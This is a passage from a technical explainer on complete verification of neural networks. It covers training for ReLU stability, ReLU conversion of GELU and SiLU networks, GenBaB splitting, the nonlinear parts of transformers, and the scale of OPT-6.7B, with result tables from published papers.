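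Even the networks trained without the stability penalty were much easier to verify than ordinary adversarially trained ones, because Xiao and colleagues had also penalized the l1 norm of the weights, set every weight below 0.001 to zero, and removed ReLUs that rarely switch. The table shows the effect of adding one method at a time for MNIST at ε = 0.1.

| Training | Test accuracy | Provable accuracy | Unstable neurons | Mean preparation time | Mean solving time |
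|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.2% | 19.0% | 1,518 | 651 s | 2,970 s |
| + l1 penalty | 99.0% | 82.2% | 505 | 79 s | 22 s |
| + small weights set to zero | 99.0% | 89.1% | 503 | 19 s | 12 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.9% | 91.6% | 278 | 10 s | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.7% | 94.3% | 101 | 5 s | 0.5 s |

For the top row, the verifier had an hour per image and ran on only 100 images. Even so, sparser weights raised provable accuracy from 19% to 89%, clearly a larger effect than that of the stability penalty.

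The table partly separates two ways in which sparsity helped. The l1 penalty removed two thirds of the unstable neurons. It can do this because the half-width of a first-layer neuron's input range is ε times the l1 norm of its weights, so a smaller norm narrows the range. Setting small weights to zero left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged but nearly halved the solving time, because the linear programs had fewer nonzero terms. A GPU verifier that multiplies full matrices gains little from those zeros, though it still benefits from narrower ranges. The l1 penalty is therefore more useful for a converted network, and it requires no bounds during training. Xiao and colleagues used the largest penalty weight that did not reduce accuracy, 0.00002 on MNIST and 0.00001 on CIFAR-10.

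**ReLU pruning** needs no extra training. The engineer runs the training images through the network and counts how often each ReLU is on. The engineer then replaces a ReLU with a constant zero if it is on for fewer than 10% of images, or with the identity function if it is off for fewer than 10%. In the table, this removed almost half of the remaining unstable neurons and lowered accuracy by 0.05 points. The 10% threshold comes from an adversarially trained MNIST network, so a converted network needs its own accuracy check at several thresholds.

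Linearity grafting (Chen et al., 2022) also replaces ReLUs with linear functions, but it targets the unstable ones. Bias shaping (Xu et al., 2024) changes the biases of unstable neurons during training until the neurons become stable. This resembles shifting the ReLU threshold, except that the shift differs from neuron to neuron.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* points out that a proof about a network modified by stability training or linear replacement does not apply to the original network. Conversion to ReLU already has this drawback, so these methods do not add a new one.

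### Penalizing changes of state without bounds

The stability penalty depends on bounds, which become loose in deep networks. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead compares each neuron's state on two actual inputs. A neuron behaves consistently if it is on for both inputs or off for both.

For each training image x, their program searches the input region for a second image x′ on which the neurons behave as differently as possible, much as an adversarial attack searches for a wrong label. It then adjusts the weights to make the network behave more alike on x and x′. Counting neurons that switch would give no gradient, so Liu and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between the pre-activations v and v′ of each hidden layer,

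v·v′ / (‖v‖ ‖v′‖),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. They add these values over the layers, with less weight on larger layers, and subtract a term for the difference between the two outputs. The training loss is the usual cross-entropy minus β times the result.

Cosine similarity is only loosely related to switching. If a layer's two pre-activations are (1, 0.1) on one image and (1, −0.1) on the other, one of the two neurons has switched, but the similarity is 0.98. The method also checks only one altered image at a time, so it cannot guarantee that any neuron is stable. Its advantage is a gradient that does not depend on how loose the bounds are.

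Liu and colleagues compared it with the stability penalty and with adversarial training on an MNIST network of about two million parameters. They trained every version at ε = 0.3 and ran α,β-CROWN for up to 120 seconds per image at three radii.

| Training | Stable at 0.1 | Proved at 0.1 | Stable at 0.2 | Proved at 0.2 | Stable at 0.3 | Proved at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 69.3% | 87.8% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
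| Stability penalty | 48.4% | 86.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Behavior consistency | 92.1% | 96.6% | 68.7% | 46.3% | 52.5% | 0.0% |
| Stability penalty, then both | 92.8% | 96.6% | 78.9% | 88.5% | 53.8% | 38.9% |

All four versions classify about 99% of test images correctly. The stability penalty did no better than adversarial training here, although it had worked well on Xiao and colleagues' small networks. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues kept the hyperparameters from the 2018 experiments, which suited much smaller networks. Bounds over six ReLU layers are also looser than over three. The comparison shows that the penalty does not transfer without new tuning, but not how well it would do with tuning.

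### Training on the output bounds

Interval-bound training targets provable robustness more directly. It propagates the input region through the network as intervals, takes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label, and computes the task loss on those worst-case scores. If the correct label still scores highest, the intervals alone prove robustness, and a verifier doesn't need to split anything. The method does not explicitly penalize unstable neurons, but it often leaves few of them because narrow intervals seldom cross zero.

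*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) does something similar with a more accurate kind of set, a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of line segments. Two neurons that depend on the same input share a segment. In the earlier example with x + 2 and −x + 2, the shared segment cancels in the sum and leaves exactly 4. Computing a zonotope's volume takes too long, so the method shrinks a simpler measure of its size, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates of all its segments.

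*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes a benchmark that allows these methods to be compared on equal terms. It contains fully connected networks with seven layers of 250 ReLUs each, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Each dataset has three versions of the network, one with ordinary training, one with interval-bound training and one with set-based training. The architecture is the same throughout, so an engineer can attribute differences in the number of unstable neurons between the three versions to training. The ordinary version is also a useful reference for a converted fully connected network, since neither has been prepared for verification.

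Published comparisons of interval-bound training with stability methods disagree. Liu and colleagues tested SABR, a later interval-bound method, and could prove 22% of 50 MNIST properties at ε = 0.1, compared with 100% for behavior consistency. But their SABR network classified only 89% of test images correctly, which is very low for MNIST and suggests poorly chosen settings. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2018 network that Mirman and colleagues trained on output bounds, which reached 99.0% accuracy and 96.6% provable accuracy at the same radius. On CIFAR-10 at slightly under 8/255, another network by Mirman and colleagues had 54% accuracy and 35% provable accuracy, well above the 40% and 20% that the stability penalty achieved. The architectures differ, which could also explain the gap, but the results are a good reason to try a loss on output bounds when the radius is large.

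### Fine-tuning a network with ordinary training

Most of this evidence comes from networks that were trained for robustness from the start, whereas a converted network begins with ordinary training. In an experiment closer to that situation, Liu and colleagues trained three ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy alone, then fine-tuned copies of each with different methods at ε = 2/255. They adjusted the settings to compare copies at similar accuracy, and ran α,β-CROWN for up to 180 seconds on each of 200 images. The table covers the smallest network (165,000 parameters) and the largest (2.5 million). The fourth column gives the share of test images that the network still classified correctly under attack.

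| Network | Fine-tuning | Test accuracy | Correct under attack | Stable neurons | Proved, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 77.6% | 10.0% | 5.3% | 1 |
| Small | Adversarial training | 69.6% | 54.3% | 50.8% | 79 |
| Small | Stability penalty | 69.3% | 56.7% | 60.9% | 89 |
| Small | Behavior consistency | 69.0% | 56.4% | 77.6% | 92 |
| Small | Stability penalty, milder | 75.0% | 26.4% | 8.5% | 3 |
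| Small | Behavior consistency, milder | 75.0% | 56.1% | 46.3% | 66 |
| Large | None | 84.2% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Large | Adversarial training | 77.8% | 60.1% | 17.0% | 2 |
| Large | Stability penalty | 78.0% | 61.2% | 21.9% | 5 |
| Large | Behavior consistency | 77.0% | 66.7% | 80.1% | 51 |
| Large | Stability penalty, milder | 83.7% | 30.3% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Large | Behavior consistency, milder | 83.3% | 61.0% | 5.6% | 2 |

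Fine-tuning can make an ordinary network provable on some images. In the small network, most of the improvement came from robustness. Adversarial training without any stability term raised the number of proofs from 1 to 79, and the stability methods added 10 to 13 more. In the large network, adversarial training made 60% of images resistant to the attack, but α,β-CROWN could prove only two images. Behavior consistency raised this to 51.

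With stability regularization, both networks lost 7 to 9 points of accuracy. When Liu and colleagues limited the drop on the large network to about one point, the verifier proved at most two of 200 images. Conversion alone typically causes a drop of that size, so engineers probably can't add provability without losing more accuracy.

The converted ResNet-18 would be harder still. The large network has six ReLU layers and roughly 62,000 ReLUs, of which 80% are stable, leaving about 12,000 unstable. The ResNet-18 has 17 ReLU layers and nine times as many ReLUs, so the same stable share would leave about 111,000 unstable, and that share is difficult to reach in a deeper network. The experiment therefore supports trying stability methods on converted networks with a handful of layers, but gives much less reason to expect success on a ResNet-18. The experiment also started from networks that had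 used ReLU throughout, though this probably matters less than depth, because conversion changed the pre-activations little in the measurements by Mirzadeh, Shvetsov and their colleagues.

### When the penalty does not work

Loose bounds can make the stability penalty ineffective for the neurons that most need to become stable. The penalty's slopes contain the factor sech²(1 + ul), which is 0.94 for the unstable neuron in the first example but only about 0.00000006 for a neuron that ranges from −5 to 2 (ul = −10). If every range is centred on zero and the half-widths start at 0.1 and triple with each layer, the factor is between 0.4 and 1 in the first three layers, about 0.00001 in the fourth and practically zero from the fifth onwards.

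The symptom is easy to recognize. The average penalty term in the later layers stays close to +1, and the number of unstable neurons there does not change however long training continues. Raising w does not help, because it mostly strengthens the push on early layers. Several other changes might:

- starting with a small ε and increasing it as neurons become stable
- using improved intervals or another tighter bound
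- penalizing the early layers first, so that narrower ranges reach the later ones
- dividing ul by the square of a typical half-width in the same layer

With the last change, a neuron with ul = −10 in a layer with a typical half-width of √10 would have a penalty of −tanh(0) = 0, and the factor would rise from 0.00000006 to 0.1. This rescaling is a simple adjustment to the formula, and Xiao and colleagues did not test it. Behavior consistency avoids the problem.

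Too strong a penalty can reduce accuracy by leaving some neurons off around every image. A stable neuron helps the network tell images apart if it keeps its state around each image but changes state between images. A neuron that is off around every image is constant and contributes nothing. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the network with only 54 unstable neurons per image lost ten points of accuracy, which is consistent with this loss of capacity.

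The penalty is probably too strong if accuracy falls on the training images as well as on new ones and a growing number of neurons have the same state for the whole dataset. Liu and colleagues varied the weight β of their method on the small CIFAR-10 network and tried to verify 50 properties at each setting. Between β = 0 and β = 3, the share of properties proved rose from 0% to 34%, while accuracy fell from 76% to 70%. Raising β from 3 to 9 increased the share of stable neurons from 61% to 74%, but accuracy fell to 66% and the share of properties proved fell slightly to 32%.

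Besides lowering the weight, an engineer can reduce the penalty on the largest layers. When Liu and colleagues did this on the same network, accuracy rose from 68% to 71% and the proved share fell from 36% to 32%, or two fewer properties. A wider network may also help, since Xiao and colleagues suspect that the penalty lowers accuracy so little on MNIST because those networks have more neurons than they need.

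A network can have many stable neurons and still fail verification. If every neuron is stable, the network is linear over the region, but that linear function may give a wrong label somewhere. The verifier then finds a counterexample quickly. Adversarial training is the remedy for this, but timeouts are a separate problem. On the two-million-parameter MNIST network at ε = 0.3, behavior consistency alone made 52.5% of neurons stable, and α,β-CROWN proved none of the properties. When Liu and colleagues added the stability penalty, 53.8% of neurons were stable and α,β-CROWN proved 38.9% of the properties.

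The network has about 48,000 ReLUs, so more than 22,000 were unstable in each version, far too many to split. The combined training probably produced tighter bounds on the neurons that remained unstable, which the share of stable neurons does not measure. An engineer who sees many stable neurons but many timeouts should therefore look at the first lower bound on the margin. If it is far below zero, adding a loss on the output bounds is more likely to help than increasing the stability penalty.

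## Deciding whether conversion beats verifying the smooth original

Branch-and-bound also works on networks that are not piecewise linear. A verifier can split the input range of a GELU or SiLU neuron so that the lines enclosing the curve fit more closely in each part, even though the curve stays nonlinear. A proof needs only a positive lower bound, so a close enough fit will do. An engineer can therefore skip conversion and verify the original network, keeping its accuracy.

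### How GenBaB splits smooth functions

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that splits on functions other than ReLU. GenBaB bounds each function with one line above and one below, then propagates these lines back to the input as α,β-CROWN does for ReLU. If the resulting bound is not positive, GenBaB splits.

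For a GELU neuron whose range crosses zero, the upper bound is the line joining the curve's two end points, and the lower bound is a tangent line. GenBaB finds the outermost valid tangent points by binary search, then moves the tangent point between them to improve the final bound. The tangent point plays the same role as the adjustable slope α in ReLU's relaxation.

Over a range from −1 to 1, GELU's upper line is 0.5x + 0.341 and one valid lower line is 0.5x, which leaves a gap of 0.341. ReLU's triangle has a gap of 0.5 over the same range, so GELU starts with the tighter relaxation. Splitting at zero removes ReLU's gap but only reduces GELU's to about 0.075 on each side. Halving both parts again leaves a gap of at most 0.023. Once the ranges are narrow, each halving cuts the gap to about a quarter of its previous size.

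Zero is the only sensible place to split a ReLU, but a smooth function can have a better split point elsewhere. GenBaB chooses the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides of the split. It computes these points in advance for ranges between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01, and stores them in a table. This took 82 seconds for a GELU network, and the same table works for every image.

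GenBaB also needs to choose which neuron to split. Running full bound propagation for every candidate would take too long. BaBSR, the quick scoring rule for ReLU, gives imprecise estimates when adapted to other functions because it drops some of the linear terms. GenBaB instead stores a linear formula for each neuron in terms of the network's input. To score a split, it updates the lines bounding the affected function, carries the bound back to the split neuron, and substitutes the stored formula, so it doesn't have to carry the bound through the earlier layers.

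The scoring rule and the choice of split points both matter on small networks. On a GELU network with four layers of 100 neurons, the adapted BaBSR rule with splits in the middle of each range verified 64 of 100 images. Using GenBaB's scoring rule raised this to 74, and also using its split points raised it to 82. With 500 neurons per layer, the adapted BaBSR version verified 39 images, GenBaB's scoring rule alone verified 36, and the rule with GenBaB's split points verified 39.

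### Results on smooth networks

Shi and colleagues trained fully connected networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and verified them at ε = 1/255, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. They removed images that plain CROWN could already verify or that an attack could make the network misclassify, and kept 100 of the rest for each network. The table compares α,β-CROWN without splitting to α,β-CROWN with GenBaB.

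| Activation | Layers × neurons per layer | Verified without splitting | Verified with GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 4 × 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid | 4 × 500 | 16 | 24 |
| Tanh | 4 × 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Tanh | 6 × 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Sine | 4 × 100 | 4 | 60 |
| Sine | 4 × 500 | 4 | 22 |
| GELU | 4 × 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU | 4 × 200 | 33 | 65 |
| GELU | 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 |

GELU had the best results at each size, though the filtering left each network with its own set of images. Splitting also raised the number of verified images from 24 to 74 for a small GELU ResNet with two residual blocks, trained and verified at 2/255.

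The gains shrink as the radius grows. On GELU networks with four layers of 100 neurons each, splitting raised the count from 39 to 65 at 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at 8/255.

The networks in all these CIFAR-10 results were adversarially trained. Shi and colleagues note that without robust training, small perturbations fool networks so easily that verification is impossible unless ε is much smaller. They also tested eight sigmoid and tanh networks from earlier work on MNIST, and splitting verified more images on six of them. On the other two, the bounds before splitting were usually too loose, possibly because those networks were not trained for robustness. An ordinary GELU network would probably have the same problem, and replacing its activation would not fix it.

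These experiments show that a verifier can handle small smooth networks directly, but none of them compares a GELU network with its own ReLU conversion, so they don't show which is easier to verify. α,β-CROWN accepts both, so an engineer can run it on the original and the converted network with the same images, ε and time limit. Conversion justifies the loss of accuracy and the extra training only if α,β-CROWN verifies noticeably more images on the converted network.

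### Finite cases and ever finer splits

A verifier that splits every unstable ReLU neuron into two parts has a finite list of linear problems, whatever the margin. With GELU, the number of parts needed to cover a neuron's input range depends on the margin. Suppose a GELU neuron with an input range from −1 to 1 enters the margin with weight −1. The linear upper bound on GELU over a part of width h is too high by at most about 0.1h². If the true margin is 0.001, parts of width 0.1 are narrow enough, and 20 of them cover the range. If the margin is 0.00001, the width has to be 0.01, which takes 200 parts.

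A good verifier uses narrow parts only near the minimum, so these counts are overestimates. If the smallest margin is positive, fine enough splits will prove the property, provided the arithmetic is exact. If the smallest margin is exactly zero, the lower bound may approach zero forever without becoming positive, and the verifier can refute the property only by finding an input where the margin is exactly zero.

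Margins that small seldom matter in practice because rounding error obscures them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gave full points to counterexamples that met the output condition only to within 0.0001, but did not let them overturn another tool's proof. An exact answer at a margin of 0.00001 would be weak evidence about the deployed program.

A more practical advantage of conversion is that it gives an engineer more second verifiers to choose from. Bright currently supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, and nnenum is also built for ReLU. PyRAT accepts many activations, but in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, its developers claim completeness only for ReLU-based networks. Verifiers' records differ, though. In the 2026 regular track, the organizers counted one incorrect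 result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT.

### What a proof says about the original network

A proof about the converted network applies to the original only if their outputs are close enough over the whole input region. Let F be the original and G the converted network, and suppose that no score differs by more than δ anywhere in the region. For the correct label c and any rival j,

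F_c(x) − F_j(x) ≥ (G_c(x) − δ) − (G_j(x) + δ) = G_c(x) − G_j(x) − 2δ.

If the verifier proves that the converted network's margin exceeds 2δ, the original is robust too.

The difficulty is that any δ one can guarantee is usually large. ReLU(x) exceeds GELU(x) by |x|·Φ(−|x|), which peaks at about 0.17 near x = ±0.75. Take a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, each connected to an output by a weight of size 0.03. If the weights all have the same sign, the swap can change that output by up to

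1,000 × 0.03 × 0.17 = 5.1,

and the proved margin would have to exceed 10.2. For SiLU, the largest difference per neuron is about 0.28, so the output can change by 8.4.

These figures are lower when the weights have mixed signs. GELU is never larger than ReLU, so positive and negative weights push the output in opposite directions, and with 500 of each the change is at most 2.55. Neurons with pre-activations far from zero also contribute little, since the two functions differ by only 0.004 at a pre-activation of 3. An engineer who has bounds on every pre-activation can add up the largest possible difference for each neuron instead of using 0.17 throughout.

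But this calculation covers only the swap. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and no fixed limit per neuron covers that effect. In a deeper network, later layers can also amplify the differences from earlier ones. Comparing the two networks on sample images can miss the largest difference between them in the region.

A verifier could bound F − G directly. VNN-LIB 2.0, the property format that the competition adopted in 2026, allows one property to refer to several networks. But the verifier would have to handle every GELU in the original, which conversion was meant to avoid. Bounding F − G is worthwhile only if it is much easier than bounding the original's margin.

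Counterexamples are easier to transfer to the original network than proofs are. If the verifier finds an image that fools the converted network, the engineer can run the original on it and see whether it gives a wrong label too. A proof is mainly useful if the converted network is the one deployed.

### What stays nonlinear in a transformer

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of text or image patches, and stores a vector for each. In the attention step, linear maps turn each token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. The score between two tokens is the product q·k of one token's query and the other's key, divided by a constant. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Normalization rescales the vectors, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately.

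ReLU conversion changes only the activation in the feed-forward layer. None of the remaining operations, listed in the table, has an exact encoding in MILP, whose constraints must be linear.

| Operation | Formula | Why MILP cannot encode it exactly | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key product | q·k | Multiplies two quantities that both vary with the input | None that keeps scores dependent on both tokens |
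| Softmax | exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) | Exponentials and division | Sparsemax or ReLU attention |
| Attention-value product | Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ | Multiplies two varying quantities | Fixed attention weights, at a large cost in flexibility |
| Layer normalization | (x − mean) / standard deviation | Squares, a square root and division | Batch normalization |
| Gated feed-forward layer | ReLU(a)·b | Multiplies two varying quantities when a > 0 | Ordinary feed-forward layer with ReLU |

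Batch normalization is the simplest substitute because an engineer can merge it into the weights. ReLU attention replaces softmax with ReLU(sᵢ)/n, where n is the number of tokens, so it is piecewise linear in the scores. Each of these substitutes changes the network much more than an activation swap does, and the model would need further training with it.

Llama's gated feed-forward layer computes SiLU(a)·b, where a and b are both linear in the layer's input. After conversion this becomes ReLU(a)·b, which is zero when a is negative and a·b when a is positive. This is not piecewise linear. For example, if a = b = x, the output for positive x is x². Conversion still helps when the verifier can show that a is never positive, because the product is then zero.

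In the remaining cases, the verifier has to enclose a product. If a lies between l and u, and b between m and M, two valid lower bounds are

ab ≥ ma + lb − lm and ab ≥ Ma + ub − uM.

GenBaB uses a weighted average of these two planes and adjusts the weight to improve the final bound. Even with both planes, the error can reach (u − l)(M − m)/4, which is 1 when both factors range from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of a at zero halves the error to 0.5, whereas splitting an ordinary ReLU's input at zero makes the ReLU exact.

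### Exact encodings of attention

Sparsemax makes part of attention suitable for an exact encoding. It returns the list of nonnegative weights summing to 1 that is closest to the scores sᵢ. Each weight is ReLU(sᵢ − τ), where the threshold τ is chosen so that the weights sum to 1. For scores of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5, the threshold is 0.5 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10.

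*Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) gives an exact encoding of a transformer that uses sparsemax. The usual algorithm for sparsemax starts by sorting the scores, so the encoding sorts them with a grid of binary variables that has a single 1 in every row and column. Further constraints determine which scores receive a positive weight. These use constants to switch a constraint on or off, as the MILP encoding of ReLU does with the bounds l and u.

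The result is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP), which allows both integer variables and products of variables. Unlike MILP, it can represent the query-key and attention-value products. Solvers typically relax these products and split the ranges of the continuous variables, much as GenBaB does, and they stop at a small numerical tolerance. Encoding attention exactly therefore does not reduce verification to a finite list of linear problems, which is what makes ReLU convenient.

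Sorting n scores takes n² binary variables. A small image transformer with three layers, three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) and 16 patches computes sparsemax 144 times on 16 scores each, so sorting alone would need 36,864 binary variables. A smaller encoding could treat τ as an unknown, encode each ReLU(sᵢ − τ) in the standard way and require the outputs to sum to 1. This would take at most 2,304 binary variables, but it wouldn't remove the products.

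Replacing softmax makes a theoretical difference. Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide any statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. His theorem covers a ReLU transformer with sparsemax, even with layer normalization, because polynomial conditions can describe division and square roots. Softmax falls outside the theorem because it uses the exponential. The known general algorithms are far too slow for a neural network, so the practical question is still how well relaxation and splitting work.

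### Vision transformers as a test case

VNN-COMP has a benchmark of two small vision transformers, which classify CIFAR-10 images after cutting them into patches. They have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and three attention heads per layer. The two-layer network has an accuracy of 59.8%, and the three-layer network has an accuracy of 62.2%. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, kept the networks small and replaced layer normalization with batch normalization. It trained both networks adversarially and added a small penalty on interval bounds for the three-layer one.

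The benchmark has 100 images per network at ε = 1/255, with a time limit of 100 seconds each. The team removed images on which an attack could fool the network or that a CROWN-like method could easily verify. Readers can count each verifier's proofs in the published result files.

The benchmark came from the GenBaB work, in which Shi and colleagues verified four similar transformers with a limit of 300 seconds per image. Those networks use ReLU in their feed-forward layers, and the benchmark's networks probably do too. GenBaB can split on ReLU and on the inputs of the other nonlinear operations, including products, division and exponentials. The table compares splitting on all of these with splitting on ReLU alone.

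| Layers | Heads | Images tested | Verified without splitting | Verified with ReLU splits only | Verified with GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 | 6 | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 | 3 | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting added 220 proofs across the four networks, and ReLU splits alone accounted for 213 of them. The attention layers were still nonlinear, but their relaxation was tight enough that the verifier rarely had to split them. This is the best argument for converting a transformer with an ordinary feed-forward layer, even though the result is not piecewise linear. The argument is not decisive, because GenBaB could also have split GELUs in a smooth version of the same transformers, and Shi and colleagues did not test one.

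A power-grid benchmark that mixes ReLU with sigmoids, sines and products gives a similar result. GenBaB proved all 22 properties for which an attack had found no counterexample. When it split only ReLUs, it proved 21 with its own rule for scoring neurons and 18 with α,β-CROWN's usual rule, so the choice of which neuron to split mattered more than the ability to split other functions.

Networks with attention become harder to verify as they grow. Shi and colleagues also tested GenBaB on three networks with a single self-attention layer, using 500 MNIST images at ε = 0.02. On the smallest network, GenBaB verified 450 of the 463 images on which the attack failed. On the largest, it verified only 232 of 482.

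Tightening the bounds inside a transformer also takes a lot of computation. *Clip-and-Verify* gives the example of a vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, for which refining every neuron would take 152,000 linear programs in each subproblem. That figure is only a rough illustration, because it counts two programs per parameter rather than two per neuron. The method avoids these programs by using faster bound updates, and it supports softmax and matrix products as well as ReLU.

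### Where conversion changes the verifier's task

Conversion makes a network piecewise linear from input to output if it is fully connected, or if it is convolutional and its other layers are linear or piecewise linear, such as batch normalization and max pooling. For example, any complete ReLU verifier that supports the layers of a GELU ResNet with batch normalization can run on the converted network.

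Many convolutional networks with smooth activations do not meet this condition. ConvNeXt uses layer normalization as well as GELU. EfficientNet uses SiLU and also multiplies whole channels by the output of a sigmoid. Swapping the activation in either network leaves these other nonlinear operations throughout, so it helps to list every operation in the exported network before fine-tuning.

Converting a transformer with ordinary feed-forward layers to ReLU lets the verifier handle those layers exactly after splitting, but the verifier must still relax attention. In a gated transformer such as Llama, conversion does not make even the feed-forward layers exact, and the verifier needs a method like GenBaB both before and after conversion.

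If the smooth network is small and adversarially trained, running GenBaB on it first makes sense, because this needs no retraining and any proof applies to the network already in use. Conversion is more attractive for a convolutional network that the engineer is willing to retrain anyway, because they can also train for tighter bounds during fine-tuning.

Such training can have a large effect. The 2026 competition includes convolutional classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes an adversarial loss with a loss on interval bounds. The narrower of the two CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 2/255 classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% of all test images robust and timed out on 6.6%.

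Interval bounds are easy to compute for GELU too, so bound-based training does not require conversion. An engineer with enough computing time can fine-tune one copy of the network with GELU and another with ReLU, using the same loss on the bounds, and keep the one with the higher provable accuracy.

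## Judging converted language models

Meta trained its OPT language models, released in 2022, with ReLU in their feed-forward layers, so they need no conversion. This makes them a test of how much ReLU alone helps with complete verification. If smooth activations were the main obstacle, complete verifiers should be able to handle OPT.

There seems to be no published case of a complete verifier handling a converted language model. Even the smallest OPT model has 125 million parameters, whereas the vision transformers in VNN-COMP have at most 76,000. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) write in *Vertex-Softmax* that exact methods can settle small instances but do not scale to ordinary softmax attention. Every layer of OPT contains softmax attention and layer normalization, and using ReLU does not change either.

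Researchers may simply not have tried a complete verifier on OPT. Nobody seems to have compared a verifier's results on an OPT model and a GELU version of it. OPT therefore suggests that ReLU is not enough for a complete proof, but it doesn't rule out that ReLU helps.

### The count for OPT-6.7B

OPT-6.7B has 32 layers, each with 16,384 ReLUs in its feed-forward part. The model applies them to every token separately, so one token passes through 32 × 16,384 = 524,288 ReLUs, and a 128-token prompt passes through about 67 million.

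How many of these ReLUs can be unstable depends on which tokens vary. OPT uses causal attention, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. If only the last token varies, every value at the earlier positions stays fixed in all 32 layers. The table assumes that 1% of the affected ReLUs are unstable.

| What varies in a 128-token prompt | Affected positions | Affected ReLUs | Unstable at 1% |
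|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 1 | 524,288 | 5,200 |
| 65th token only | 64 | 33.6 million | 336,000 |
| All tokens | 128 | 67.1 million | 671,000 |

Varying only the first token affects all 128 positions, just as varying every token does. Models like BERT have no case that needs less computation, because each position attends to all the others, so a change to any token affects every position in the first layer.

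Varying only the last token also makes attention simpler. The keys and values at earlier positions are constants, so the last token's score with each earlier position is linear in its query. Only its score with itself multiplies two varying quantities, its query and its key. The softmax and the layer normalization are still nonlinear.

The 5,200 unstable neurons in the first row are close to the 5,600 estimated for the converted ResNet-18. Both counts assume that 1% of neurons are unstable. Keeping the count that low would require very tight bounds, and 1% is optimistic for a language model because the bounds have to pass through many attention layers.

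Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, measured how quickly attention loosens bounds in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. He let the vectors that a head reads move by a small fraction of their length and bounded each attention weight. At 1%, the upper bound on a head's least certain weight was typically about 14 times the lower bound, and at 2% it was about 190 times. These ratios are for a single head on a known input region, and the next layer has to start from the wider region that results.

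Layer normalization adds to the problem if the verifier bounds it one coordinate at a time, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on all coordinates together. Ataei calculates that bounding the variance this way overestimates its second-order part, which grows with the square of the perturbation, by a factor of d − 1, where d is the length of the vector. The factor is 767 for GPT-2 small and would be 4,095 for OPT-6.7B, which normalizes its vectors twice in each layer.

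Suppose only the last token varies, and loose bounds raise the share of unstable ReLUs from 1% in the first two layers to 90% in the other 30. The total is then about 443,000 unstable ReLUs, compared with about 5,200 if the share stayed at 1% in every layer.

Memory is also an obstacle. In single precision, the weights of OPT-6.7B take about 27 gigabytes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU with 24 gigabytes. The verifier's developers list support for 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic in that report, so storing the weights in 16 bits may not work. Lower and upper bounds for 67 million neurons take another 0.54 gigabytes per subproblem. A GPU with 80 gigabytes could hold the weights and the bounds for about 100 subproblems if the verifier stored nothing else.

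### BuFFeT on sentiment classifiers

Recent work on verifying transformers deals with much smaller models, and most of it improves the bounds on attention. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) presents BuFFeT, which tightens the bounds on products such as the one between a query and a key.

Suppose that two numbers q and k each range from −1 to 1. Two planes lie above their product:

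A = q − k + 1 and B = k − q + 1.

At q = 1 and k = −1 the product is −1. Plane B gives exactly −1 there, but plane A gives 3. At q = −1 and k = 1 it is the other way round. The smaller of the two planes is a better bound than either alone, and one can write it as

min(A, B) = A − ReLU(A − B).

A verifier can relax this ReLU like any other, using a line with slope α between 0 and 1 as the lower bound. This gives the plane (1 − α)A + αB, the same kind of weighted average that GenBaB uses for products. The ReLU is part of the verifier's calculation, not the model, so this improvement does not depend on conversion.

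One version of BuFFeT chooses α = 0 or α = 1 by a quick rule. The other uses gradient steps to search for the best α for each product. The baseline, an earlier method for transformers, always uses plane A.

Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on ten sentiment classifiers with ReLU activations. Eight were transformers with one to six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact model with four layers. The classifiers judged either film reviews (SST) or Yelp reviews. Each classifier had 140 tasks. In each task, the verifier searched for the largest ε at which it could prove that the label stays the same when the embedding of one word (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model) moves by up to ε. The table gives the average time per task in seconds.

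| Classifier | Baseline | BuFFeT, quick rule | BuFFeT, gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
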